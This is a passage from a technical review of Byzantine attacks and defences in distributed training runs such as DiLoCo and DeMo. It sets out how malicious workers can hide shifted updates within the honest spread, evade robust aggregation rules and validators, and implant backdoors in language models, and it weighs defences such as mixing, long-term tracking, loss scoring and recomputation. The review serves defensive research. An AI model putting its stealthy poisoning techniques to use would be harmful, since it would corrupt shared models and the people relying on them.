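
When a plain mean beats every robust rule, there is reason to check the strength of the attacks before recommending the mean. In Malinovsky and colleagues' original image experiments, the mean matched or beat the geometric median in all twelve comparisons, nine of them under mild attacks and three without an attack. They then let the attacker try four much stronger messages on the geometric median in each round and send the most harmful one. Accuracy under the plain mean fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing, while accuracy under the geometric median was 36.5%. Three of the four messages were several standard deviations from the honest average, so the result is weak evidence about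 hidden attacks, but it shows why a plain mean is unsafe.

An attacked run sometimes does better than its control. Reversed updates shorten a plain mean, so if 20% of workers send the negative of the honest average, the aggregate points the same way but is 0.6 times as long. This amounts to a 40% cut in the outer learning rate, which helps if the rate was too high. Muon's step size does not depend on the aggregate's length, which explains much of the plain mean's success in the table above, but the step size of DiLoCo's outer optimiser does. An unattacked run with 0.6 times the outer rate would show whether the attack did anything beyond shortening the outer steps.

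The evaluator should report results for the final model rather than the best checkpoint, which can hide damage that appears late in training. Honest workers seem to agree least at that stage, judging by the cosine similarities in Streaming DiLoCo.

A comparison between values of H can also mislead if one of them trains badly even without an attack. Malinovsky and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared Muon with a simpler rescaling method, which reached only 50.8% without an attack, against 88.6% for Muon. When they started both methods from the same unattacked checkpoint, the methods reached 90.8% and 91.4%, and Muon's advantage under attack was only one to three points. An evaluator can do the same with different values of H, and can then test the late stage of training with little compute. However, the checkpoint comes from a run with one value of H, which may give that value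 an advantage.

### Language-model experiments with one gradient per round

Malinovsky and colleagues' later language-model runs are the best controlled of the recent tests. They trained a 38-million-parameter model for 1,200 rounds on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The server used a geometric median to combine messages from seven honest workers and two others. They ran each setting with five seeds. In the directional attack, the two malicious workers moved every parameter in the direction opposite to the sign of its honest average, by a multiple of its standard deviation. The table gives perplexity per byte of text.

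| Optimiser | Benign copies | Shift of about 0.26 standard deviations | Shift of about 7.9 standard deviations | −5 times the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 5.038 | 6.676 | 7.034 | 8.035 |
| Normalised gradient descent | 3.620 | 3.695 | 3.789 | 3.599 |
| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.345 | 2.358 | 2.315 |
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.920 | 1.938 | 1.876 |

The smaller shift is well inside the spread of honest updates, but it did most of the damage that a shift thirty times as large did. With AdamW, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by 0.033 under the small shift and 0.039 under the large one.

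This follows from how the geometric median works. Suppose the honest deviations are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the shift. With seven honest workers and two identical malicious updates, the geometric median coincides with the malicious update as long as the shift is less than 0.30 times the typical honest distance from the average. For larger shifts, the median moves no further than 0.30 times that distance, however large the shift. The small attack, at 0.26, was already near this maximum. An evaluator who tests only large shifts would learn roughly how much damage is possible under this rule, but not that an attacker can do it almost undetected.

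In all of this work, workers sent a message after every gradient instead of taking many local steps first. Except in the AdamW runs, the message was a running average that gave the newest gradient a weight of 0.1, which reduces noise about as much as averaging 19 gradients. These messages therefore contained accumulated gradients, but the workers never trained separately, so they could not drift apart.

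Malinovsky and colleagues also varied this weight in the image experiments, which bears more directly on accumulation. The attack shifted each parameter by 0.45 standard deviations. The second column gives the number of independent gradients whose average would have the same noise.

| Weight of newest gradient | Equivalent number of gradients | Muon, no attack | Muon, attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
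| 1 | 1 | 75.5% | 73.4% | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 88.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 88.0% | 74.0% | 14.0 |
| 0.03 | 66 | 78.3% | 51.0% | 27.3 |

The more gradients each message accumulated, the more the attack reduced accuracy. This counts against the view that averaging out noise protects the defender. The data were very uneven, so averaging would have left large lasting differences between workers, but that alone would make the accuracy loss level off rather than keep rising. A longer average also changes more slowly, so an attack that opposes it pushes in a steadier direction, and its shifts add up better from round to round. The missing control may also account for part of the effect, since the unattacked runs had 25 honest workers and the attacked ones 20. With plain gradient descent, the accuracy loss was largest at a weight of 0.3, though at 0.03 the model reached only 18% accuracy without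 an attack, so it could not fall much further. Repeating the sweep with benign copies would be useful and take little compute.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) tested normalised momentum, in which the server rescales the aggregate to a fixed length before every step. This stops malicious workers from causing a huge step. But if the honest signal is weak and the aggregate consists mostly of the shift added by malicious workers, the model still takes a full-length step in the wrong direction.

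Bolatov and colleagues trained a tiny GPT with 0.4 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Three of the 20 workers were malicious, and each honest worker had its own continuous stretch of text. Workers again sent a momentum average after each gradient and took no separate local steps. The server averaged each message with its nearest neighbours before applying a robust rule. Under A Little Is Enough with z = 1, normalised momentum reached a perplexity of 10.59 with the geometric median, 10.66 with the coordinate-wise median and 10.73 with Krum. Under simple sign reversal the figures were 10.22 to 10.34, so the hidden attack may have done slightly more harm. They report no perplexity without an attack, so it is unknown how much harm either attack did.

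### Attacks on compressed messages

In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026), the server randomly picks a fraction of the gradient's entries each round, and every worker sends only those entries. The server fills in the rest with zeros and keeps a momentum average for each worker. The malicious workers use a version of A Little Is Enough that changes only the selected entries. They choose the multiplier that moves the aggregate furthest from the average honest momentum, which tests the aggregation rule much better than a fixed mild multiplier.

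The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten honest workers throughout and a trimmed mean. Gupta and colleagues found that their method did better than an earlier compressed method under both A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation, but they give detailed figures only for inner-product manipulation. The next table shows how many rounds their method needed to reach 85% accuracy on MNIST or 40% on CIFAR-10.

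| Task and fraction of entries sent | One malicious worker | Three malicious workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | 81.0 | 133.8 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 100% | 10.6 | 18.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 25.2 | 86.8 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 75% | 28.4 | 67.6 | 2.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that heavier compression makes training more vulnerable. The CIFAR-10 results support this, but on MNIST two extra attackers slowed training by the same factor with or without compression.

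This is only partly relevant to DeMo. With a shared selection, every worker reports the same entries, whereas each DeMo worker sends its own largest coefficients. Malicious DeMo workers could concentrate on coefficients that few honest workers send, and might outnumber them there, so a DeMo test should let the attackers choose which coefficients to send. The experiments also used one gradient per round, and Gupta and colleagues leave the case of several local steps to future work.

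### How many malicious workers to assume

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on attacks assumes far more malicious participants than real federated learning would face, an objection that applies to a test with 20% malicious workers. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The objection carries some weight coming from these researchers, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had tested min-max with 20% malicious workers a year earlier.

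With more realistic shares of malicious participants, they found that even a plain mean trained well. When 0.01% of participants sent malicious updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST. The ten-point loss is still concerning with so few attackers, but robust rules lost less than 1% in most settings even with 1% malicious participants. Limiting the length of each update protected about as well as more complicated rules.

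Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered federated learning between organisations, with up to about a hundred participants. They thought malicious updates were unlikely to be a major risk there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. That argument fits a DiLoCo run between approved partners quite well.

It fits an open volunteer run much less well. With eight replicas of the model, one malicious participant is 12.5% of the total, and 25% means two replicas instead of 250 million phones. The attacker can join without breaking into anyone's device or signing a contract. Phone-based systems draw a small sample of participants each round, so a particular attacker rarely takes part, while a DiLoCo worker usually contributes to every round. The hardware for a large model is expensive, which limits how many replicas one person can run, but an attacker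 may need only one. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a single participant could implant hidden behaviour in a language model during geographically distributed training.

The range of attacker shares worth testing therefore depends on who can join and how many replicas there will be. For an open run, the evaluator should test with a single malicious worker and with the largest number the chosen rule is supposed to withstand. In the example above, one attacker alongside eight honest workers is 11% of the total. It would be reasonable to add a 1% share for a run with hundreds of replicas, but that share is impossible with only eight.

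## Choosing defences and checking what they leave open

A hidden attack that shifts the aggregate by c times the honest spread s can cancel a fraction of up to cR of the honest progress in a round. A defender can lower R by making honest updates more alike, or lower c with a rule that gives malicious updates less weight. The defender can also track each worker over many rounds, or check an update directly instead of comparing it with the others. Long rounds reduce the overhead of some of these defences but make others nearly useless.

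### Reducing the honest spread

The simplest way to reduce the spread is to use a larger batch. Quadrupling the number of examples per step halves the noise in every gradient. A longer round also averages out noise, but it gives workers more time to drift apart. A larger batch avoids this extra drift, but allows fewer steps when the amount of data is fixed.

Worker momentum is a defence for runs that synchronise at every step. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, instead of the newest gradient g. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains that honest noise partly cancels in this average, while a malicious shift in a constant direction does not. This narrows the spread of honest updates, so an attacker has to send a smaller shift to stay within it. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests with 25 workers, momentum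 generally improved every aggregation rule, especially against A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) found that momentum and a robust rule worked best together, and either one alone did poorly against some attacks.

An accumulated update already averages out much of the gradient noise. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces noise as much as averaging 19 gradients, whereas a 500-step round averages 500. The next table gives R in the simple model with g = 0.1 and σ = 1.

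| Measure | H = 1, ζ = 0 | H = 1, ζ = 0.1 | H = 500, ζ = 0 | H = 500, ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.05 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Batch four times as large | 5 | 5.10 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| Worker momentum, β = 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

At H = 1, momentum divides R by about four even when workers' data differ. At H = 500 with differing data, it reduces R by less than a tenth. The reduction may be even smaller, because momentum averages over about 19 rounds and the run lasts only 20. The average contribution to each message would be nine rounds (4,500 local steps) old and would come from a quite different version of the model. Longer averaging made an attack on uneven data more harmful in Malinovsky and colleagues' image experiments, which is another reason for caution.

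DiLoCo's outer momentum does not fill this role, because it is applied after aggregation. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same arrangement with one gradient per round. It proves that the method converges, but the method's resilience is limited by that of the underlying aggregation rule, and the paper warns that momentum can accumulate the rule's errors.

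Variance reduction removes more of the sampling noise. In *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2019), each worker stores a gradient for every training example. When the worker sees an example again, it subtracts the stored gradient from the new one and adds the average of all stored gradients. This method is poorly suited to language-model pretraining, where a worker may see most documents only once.

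*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) gives two methods that avoid the storage. The first applies momentum twice, which roughly halves the remaining variance but doubles the average age of what the worker sends. The second computes each batch's gradient at both the current and the previous parameters, and uses the difference to update the running average. Applied between DiLoCo rounds, the second method would require training on every round's data twice, once from the old shared model and once from the new. This would double the computation, and after 500 steps the two training paths might differ too much for their noise to cancel.

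None of these methods removes heterogeneity. Wu and colleagues bound the squared error of the geometric median by a multiple of two terms, one for the noise within each worker and one for the differences between workers' average gradients. Averaging over time shrinks only the noise term. Li and colleagues also get an error proportional to κζ², where κ is the robustness coefficient. To reduce ζ, the operator has to change the data, for example by shuffling documents thoroughly before assigning them to workers. Such shuffling is easy if a coordinator hands out public web text, but impossible if participants contribute private data.

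### Mixing updates before aggregation

The aggregator can also average updates across workers before it applies a robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes bucketing, which puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and passes the averages to the rule. Averaging partly cancels the differences between workers in a group and adds negligible computation.

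The drawback is that one malicious update contaminates its group's average. If two of ten workers are malicious and the groups are pairs, there is an 8 in 9 chance that two of the five averages contain a malicious update. The malicious share of the rule's inputs then rises from 20% to 40%. With three malicious workers, most of the pairs are contaminated in two rounds out of three.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, introduced in *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), avoids random groups by replacing each update with the average of its n − m nearest neighbours, counting itself. A robust rule is then applied to these averages. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues tested the method on very unevenly divided MNIST digits with 17 workers, 4 of them malicious. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

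| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing raised each rule's lowest accuracy, but it did not help against every attack. Under A Little Is Enough, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. These are the highest accuracies at any point in training, so the final models may have been worse. The workers used momentum and sent a message after every gradient.

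Mixing helps Krum in a small example with ten workers, two of them malicious, where the honest deviations are equally long and at right angles to each other. At the min-max limit of 1.06s, Krum alone outputs a malicious update, so the aggregate shifts by the full 1.06s. With mixing, each update becomes an average of eight that includes both malicious ones, because the malicious updates are no further from honest updates than honest updates are from each other. Every mixed update shifts by a quarter of 1.06s, or 0.27s, and so does the output of any rule applied to them. This greatly improves Krum but doesn't improve the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, which already limit the shift to about 0.28s and 0.27s without mixing.

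The guarantee for mixing is of little use in small runs. Mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most 8m(κ + 1)/(n − m), a bound that can improve on κ only if fewer than one worker in nine is malicious. Mixing adds relatively little computation when rounds are long, because ten workers need 45 distance calculations per round whether the round contains one local step or 500.

Centred clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, gives a similar limit with less computation. It starts from the previous round's aggregate, shortens any deviation from it that is longer than a radius τ, and averages the results. If a share α of the workers is malicious, they can contribute at most ατ to the new aggregate, which is 0.2s when α = 0.2 and τ = s. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the operator must know the noise level in advance and that the proof covers only about 10% malicious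 workers. The sweep over H provides the noise level, but the limit on the malicious share remains.

### Finding a common direction within a round

An update can pass a check on its distance from the mean and still be easy to detect. The malicious workers in A Little Is Enough and min-max all send the same update, whereas independent honest updates are about 1.4s apart, so a search for duplicates would find the malicious ones.

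Divide-and-conquer, a rule that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed along with their attacks, looks for what such updates have in common:

1. Find the direction in which the updates vary most, known as the principal component.
2. Project every update onto that direction.
3. Discard a fixed fraction of the updates with the largest projections, and average the rest.

For very large models, they carry out the first two steps on fewer dimensions. A run with few workers can avoid this approximation by working from the inner products between updates.

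The rule works when the malicious updates together create more variation than any honest deviation does. If honest deviations are equally long and at right angles to each other, this happens when the malicious shift exceeds s√(1/m + 1/h), where m is the number of malicious workers and h the number of honest ones. This threshold is 0.35s with 10 malicious workers out of 50, and 0.79s with 2 out of 10. With one malicious worker and eight honest ones, it is 1.06s, exactly the largest shift that min-max allows, so the rule offers no protection against a single malicious worker that satisfies the min-max condition.

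In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments, divide-and-conquer reduced the worst loss of accuracy compared with earlier robust rules. The loss fell from 36.8 to 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, from 32.5 to 6.3 with VGG11, from 11.6 to 1.8 on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST. The result is more convincing because the most damaging attack on the new rule was one they had designed specifically against it. However, these runs used single gradients and 50 to 100 workers, and the guarantee assumes that all honest workers draw from the same distribution.

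With heterogeneous data, the main direction of variation may separate honest workers from each other. Suppose four honest workers train on prose and four on code, so that their updates lie at distance s on either side of the mean. This split creates five times the variation of two malicious updates at distance s. The rule would then discard honest workers from one or both groups. Long rounds make this weakness worse, because lasting differences between honest workers then account for more of the spread. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claim a substantial advantage over earlier rules only when the attacker could not see honest updates.

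Attackers can also add separate noise to each copy. For the copies to be as far apart as honest workers' updates, each needs noise of length s, which uses up most of the distance that min-max allows. With eight honest workers, this lowers the maximum common shift from 1.06s to 0.35s. Divide-and-conquer and a search for duplicates would both miss a shift this small, but its direction can still stay the same from round to round.

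### Keeping records across rounds

Most of the rules so far treat each round separately. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can reliably find the best model unless it uses information about which worker sent which update in earlier rounds. For a bowl-shaped loss, the remaining error is at least of order ασ²/λ, where λ is the smallest curvature. Honest and malicious messages together can look exactly like the honest messages of a different problem with a different best model, so the collection of messages alone is not enough to distinguish the two problems.

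The proof requires at least 16 malicious workers for a run of 20 rounds and 41 for 10,000 rounds, so it does not strictly apply to a DiLoCo run with eight workers. Such a run still has the underlying weakness, because a small shift repeated in every round accumulates however few workers there are.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues' safeguard adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds. It picks a reference worker whose sum lies within a threshold of more than half of the sums, then removes any worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold from the reference worker's. A constant shift stands out more as rounds accumulate, because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds while honest noise grows only with the square root of that number.

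In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them malicious, the safeguard reached about 92% accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack with z = 0.3, matching training with honest workers only. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum reached 21% to 22%. Attackers who sent −0.6 times their gradient stayed below the safeguard's threshold and lowered accuracy to 89%. On CIFAR-100, the same attack lowered accuracy to 60%, compared with about 68% under the attacks that the safeguard caught.

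Such records are more useful when training has more rounds. If a defender already knows which direction to check, and a worker's updates are shifted by z standard deviations along it, the worker's average deviation after T rounds is z, with a standard error of 1/√T. The shift therefore reaches three standard errors after 9/z² rounds, which is 9 rounds for z = 1 and about 56 for z = 0.4. A run of 10,000 local steps at H = 500 has only 20 rounds, so the defender would find the larger shift almost halfway through but would not find the smaller one before the run ended.

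The defender usually doesn't know the direction, and checking each of a model's millions of parameters separately would produce thousands of false alarms. The safeguard avoids this by comparing whole sums. z now measures the length of the shift in units of s. If the safeguard's threshold equals the typical distance between two honest sums, it removes the attacker after about 7/z² rounds. An attacker who knows this can choose the largest z that stays hidden for the whole run. The next table shows the resulting totals for a plain mean of the remaining updates, with 20% malicious workers and no heterogeneity. Honest training moves the model a distance of 1,000.

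| H | Rounds | Largest z that stays hidden | Total shift with safeguard | Total shift without it, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.026 | 53 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.26 | 53 | 200 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.59 | 53 | 89 |

The safeguard limits the total to the same value at every H. Longer rounds give the defender fewer observations, but each has less noise relative to the signal, and the two effects cancel. Without the safeguard, an attacker could do less over 20 long rounds than with single gradients, so the safeguard is essential for single gradients but only moderately useful for the long rounds.

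Heterogeneity removes much of this protection, because an honest worker with unusual data also deviates in the same direction every round. With ζ = 0.1, the threshold has to be about ten times higher to keep honest workers in, which raises the limit on the total to about 530. That is more than the attacker could achieve without any safeguard at H = 100 or H = 500. Giving each worker a fresh random share of the data every round would help, because the honest deviations would then change direction and partly cancel.

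Real open runs may have far more than 20 rounds. The batch sizes and participation figures that Lidin and colleagues give for Covenant-72B imply about 5,500 rounds. That is enough for the safeguard to catch a shift of 0.04s from a worker who stayed throughout. But at least 70 participants came and went during that run, and an attacker who rejoins under a new identity starts with a clean record. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that the safeguard still works if it readmits everyone at the start of each window, though each reset discards any earlier evidence.

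### Checking the update itself

A validator can apply a worker's update to the shared model and measure whether the loss falls on held-out data. This check does not require most workers to be honest, but a small sample makes the measurement noisy. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested Zeno, a rule that scores gradients this way, and it reached only 22% accuracy when malicious workers reversed their gradients. They suggest that Zeno used too few samples to detect the reversal.

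In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, a validator for open runs, which Covenant-72B later adopted. They first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model with DeMo over 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validator scored five participants on a small random batch of data. Because the scores varied greatly between rounds, the validator converted them into rankings and combined these into a long-term rating, much like a chess rating. The aggregator used updates from the 15 participants with the best overall scores.

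Gauntlet also assigns each participant its own data and checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that data than on other data. This catches participants who copy someone else's update. It should also catch the standard form of A Little Is Enough, which submits an average of honest updates plus a shift, because that update is no better on the attacker's assigned data than on other data. To pass this check, the attacker has to do the assigned training and add a shift to the result.

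The assigned-data check matters because a loss score alone can favour a hidden attack. Suppose R = 3 and the honest mean would lower the loss by 1 unit without curvature. Suppose curvature reduces this gain by 0.05 units per unit of squared length, measured in lengths of the honest mean. An honest update has a squared length of 10, mostly from noise, so it lowers the loss by 0.5 units. An attacker who averages many honest updates removes almost all the noise. The attacker can then either cancel nearly half of the honest progress in its own update or add a shift of length s at right angles to the gradient, and still score 0.5. Gauntlet uses a smaller test step, which reduces this advantage.

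An attacker who trains honestly has its own noise and less room to add a shift, but a shift of 0.3s at right angles would lower its score only from 0.5 to about 0.46. Gauntlet's scores vary so much that a validator would struggle to see that difference. The attacker could also compensate by training on more data, since a participant who processed twice as much data clearly outperformed the others in Lidin and colleagues' simulations. Those simulations covered extra data and participants who had fallen out of step, but not hidden attacks, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious participants may go undetected. A backdoor is even harder to catch this way, because it need not affect the loss on ordinary text.

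With few rounds, ratings have little time to stabilise. If a validator scores 5 of 24 participants per round, each participant gets about four scores in a 20-round run. But when rounds are long, scoring everyone more thoroughly adds relatively little computation. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so testing ten updates on 100 batches each takes as much computation as about 330 training steps. At H = 500, ten workers take 5,000 training steps per round in total, so the testing adds about 7% to the round's computation.

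Recomputation is the only check here that does not depend on the honest spread. The validator repeats some of a worker's local steps from the same starting point, with the same data and optimiser state, and compares the results. It can then detect a shift far smaller than s, because it compares the worker's result with the correct one instead of with other workers' results. In a ten-worker run, repeating all of one randomly chosen worker's steps each round adds 10% to the computation and gives any particular worker an 88% chance of being audited at least once in 20 rounds.

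The comparison can be exact only if the hardware and software are identical, because different accelerators round numbers differently and the differences grow over hundreds of steps. An attacker can hide within whatever tolerance the operator allows. Repeating shorter segments between saved checkpoints keeps the tolerance small, but the worker must commit to those checkpoints before learning which segment the validator will choose. The operator must also control the data, because a worker who trains correctly on poisoned documents passes the check. Lidin and colleagues preferred scoring to recomputation partly because they wanted participants to be free to improve on the standard training procedure, which exact checks would rule out.

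### Matching defences to the measurements

When 20% of workers are malicious and the rule caps the shift at 0.2s to 0.3s, a hidden attack can cancel 20% to 30% of the honest progress at R = 1 and 60% to 90% at R = 3. The table uses R = 1 and R = 3 as rough boundaries. "Few" rounds means up to about 50, and at 50 rounds the safeguard can detect a constant shift of about 0.4s. Heterogeneity is high if R stops falling as H rises and the paired-worker test shows that most of the spread comes from lasting differences in data.

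| Measured R | Heterogeneity | Rounds | Defences to try first | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Low | Many | Trimmed mean or centred clipping, with the safeguard | Very small constant shifts, including backdoors |
| Below 1 | Low | Few | Divide-and-conquer, with a loss score for every update | A lone attacker, and shifts too small to affect the score |
| 1 to 3 | Low | Many | Larger batches or moderate worker momentum, then the same rules and the safeguard | Attackers who rejoin under new identities |
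| 1 to 3 | Low | Few | Larger batches, a trimmed mean and random recomputation | Shifts within the recomputation tolerance |
| Above 3, or too high to measure | Low | Any | Larger batches, then a new measurement of R; recomputation if R stays high | Most hidden shifts, if the operator relies on filtering alone |
| Any | High | Many | Reshuffled data, nearest-neighbour mixing, and the safeguard once data rotate between workers | Shifts that resemble lasting differences in data |
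| Any | High | Few | Reshuffled data and recomputation, or approved participants if the data must stay private | Poisoned data that the operator cannot inspect |
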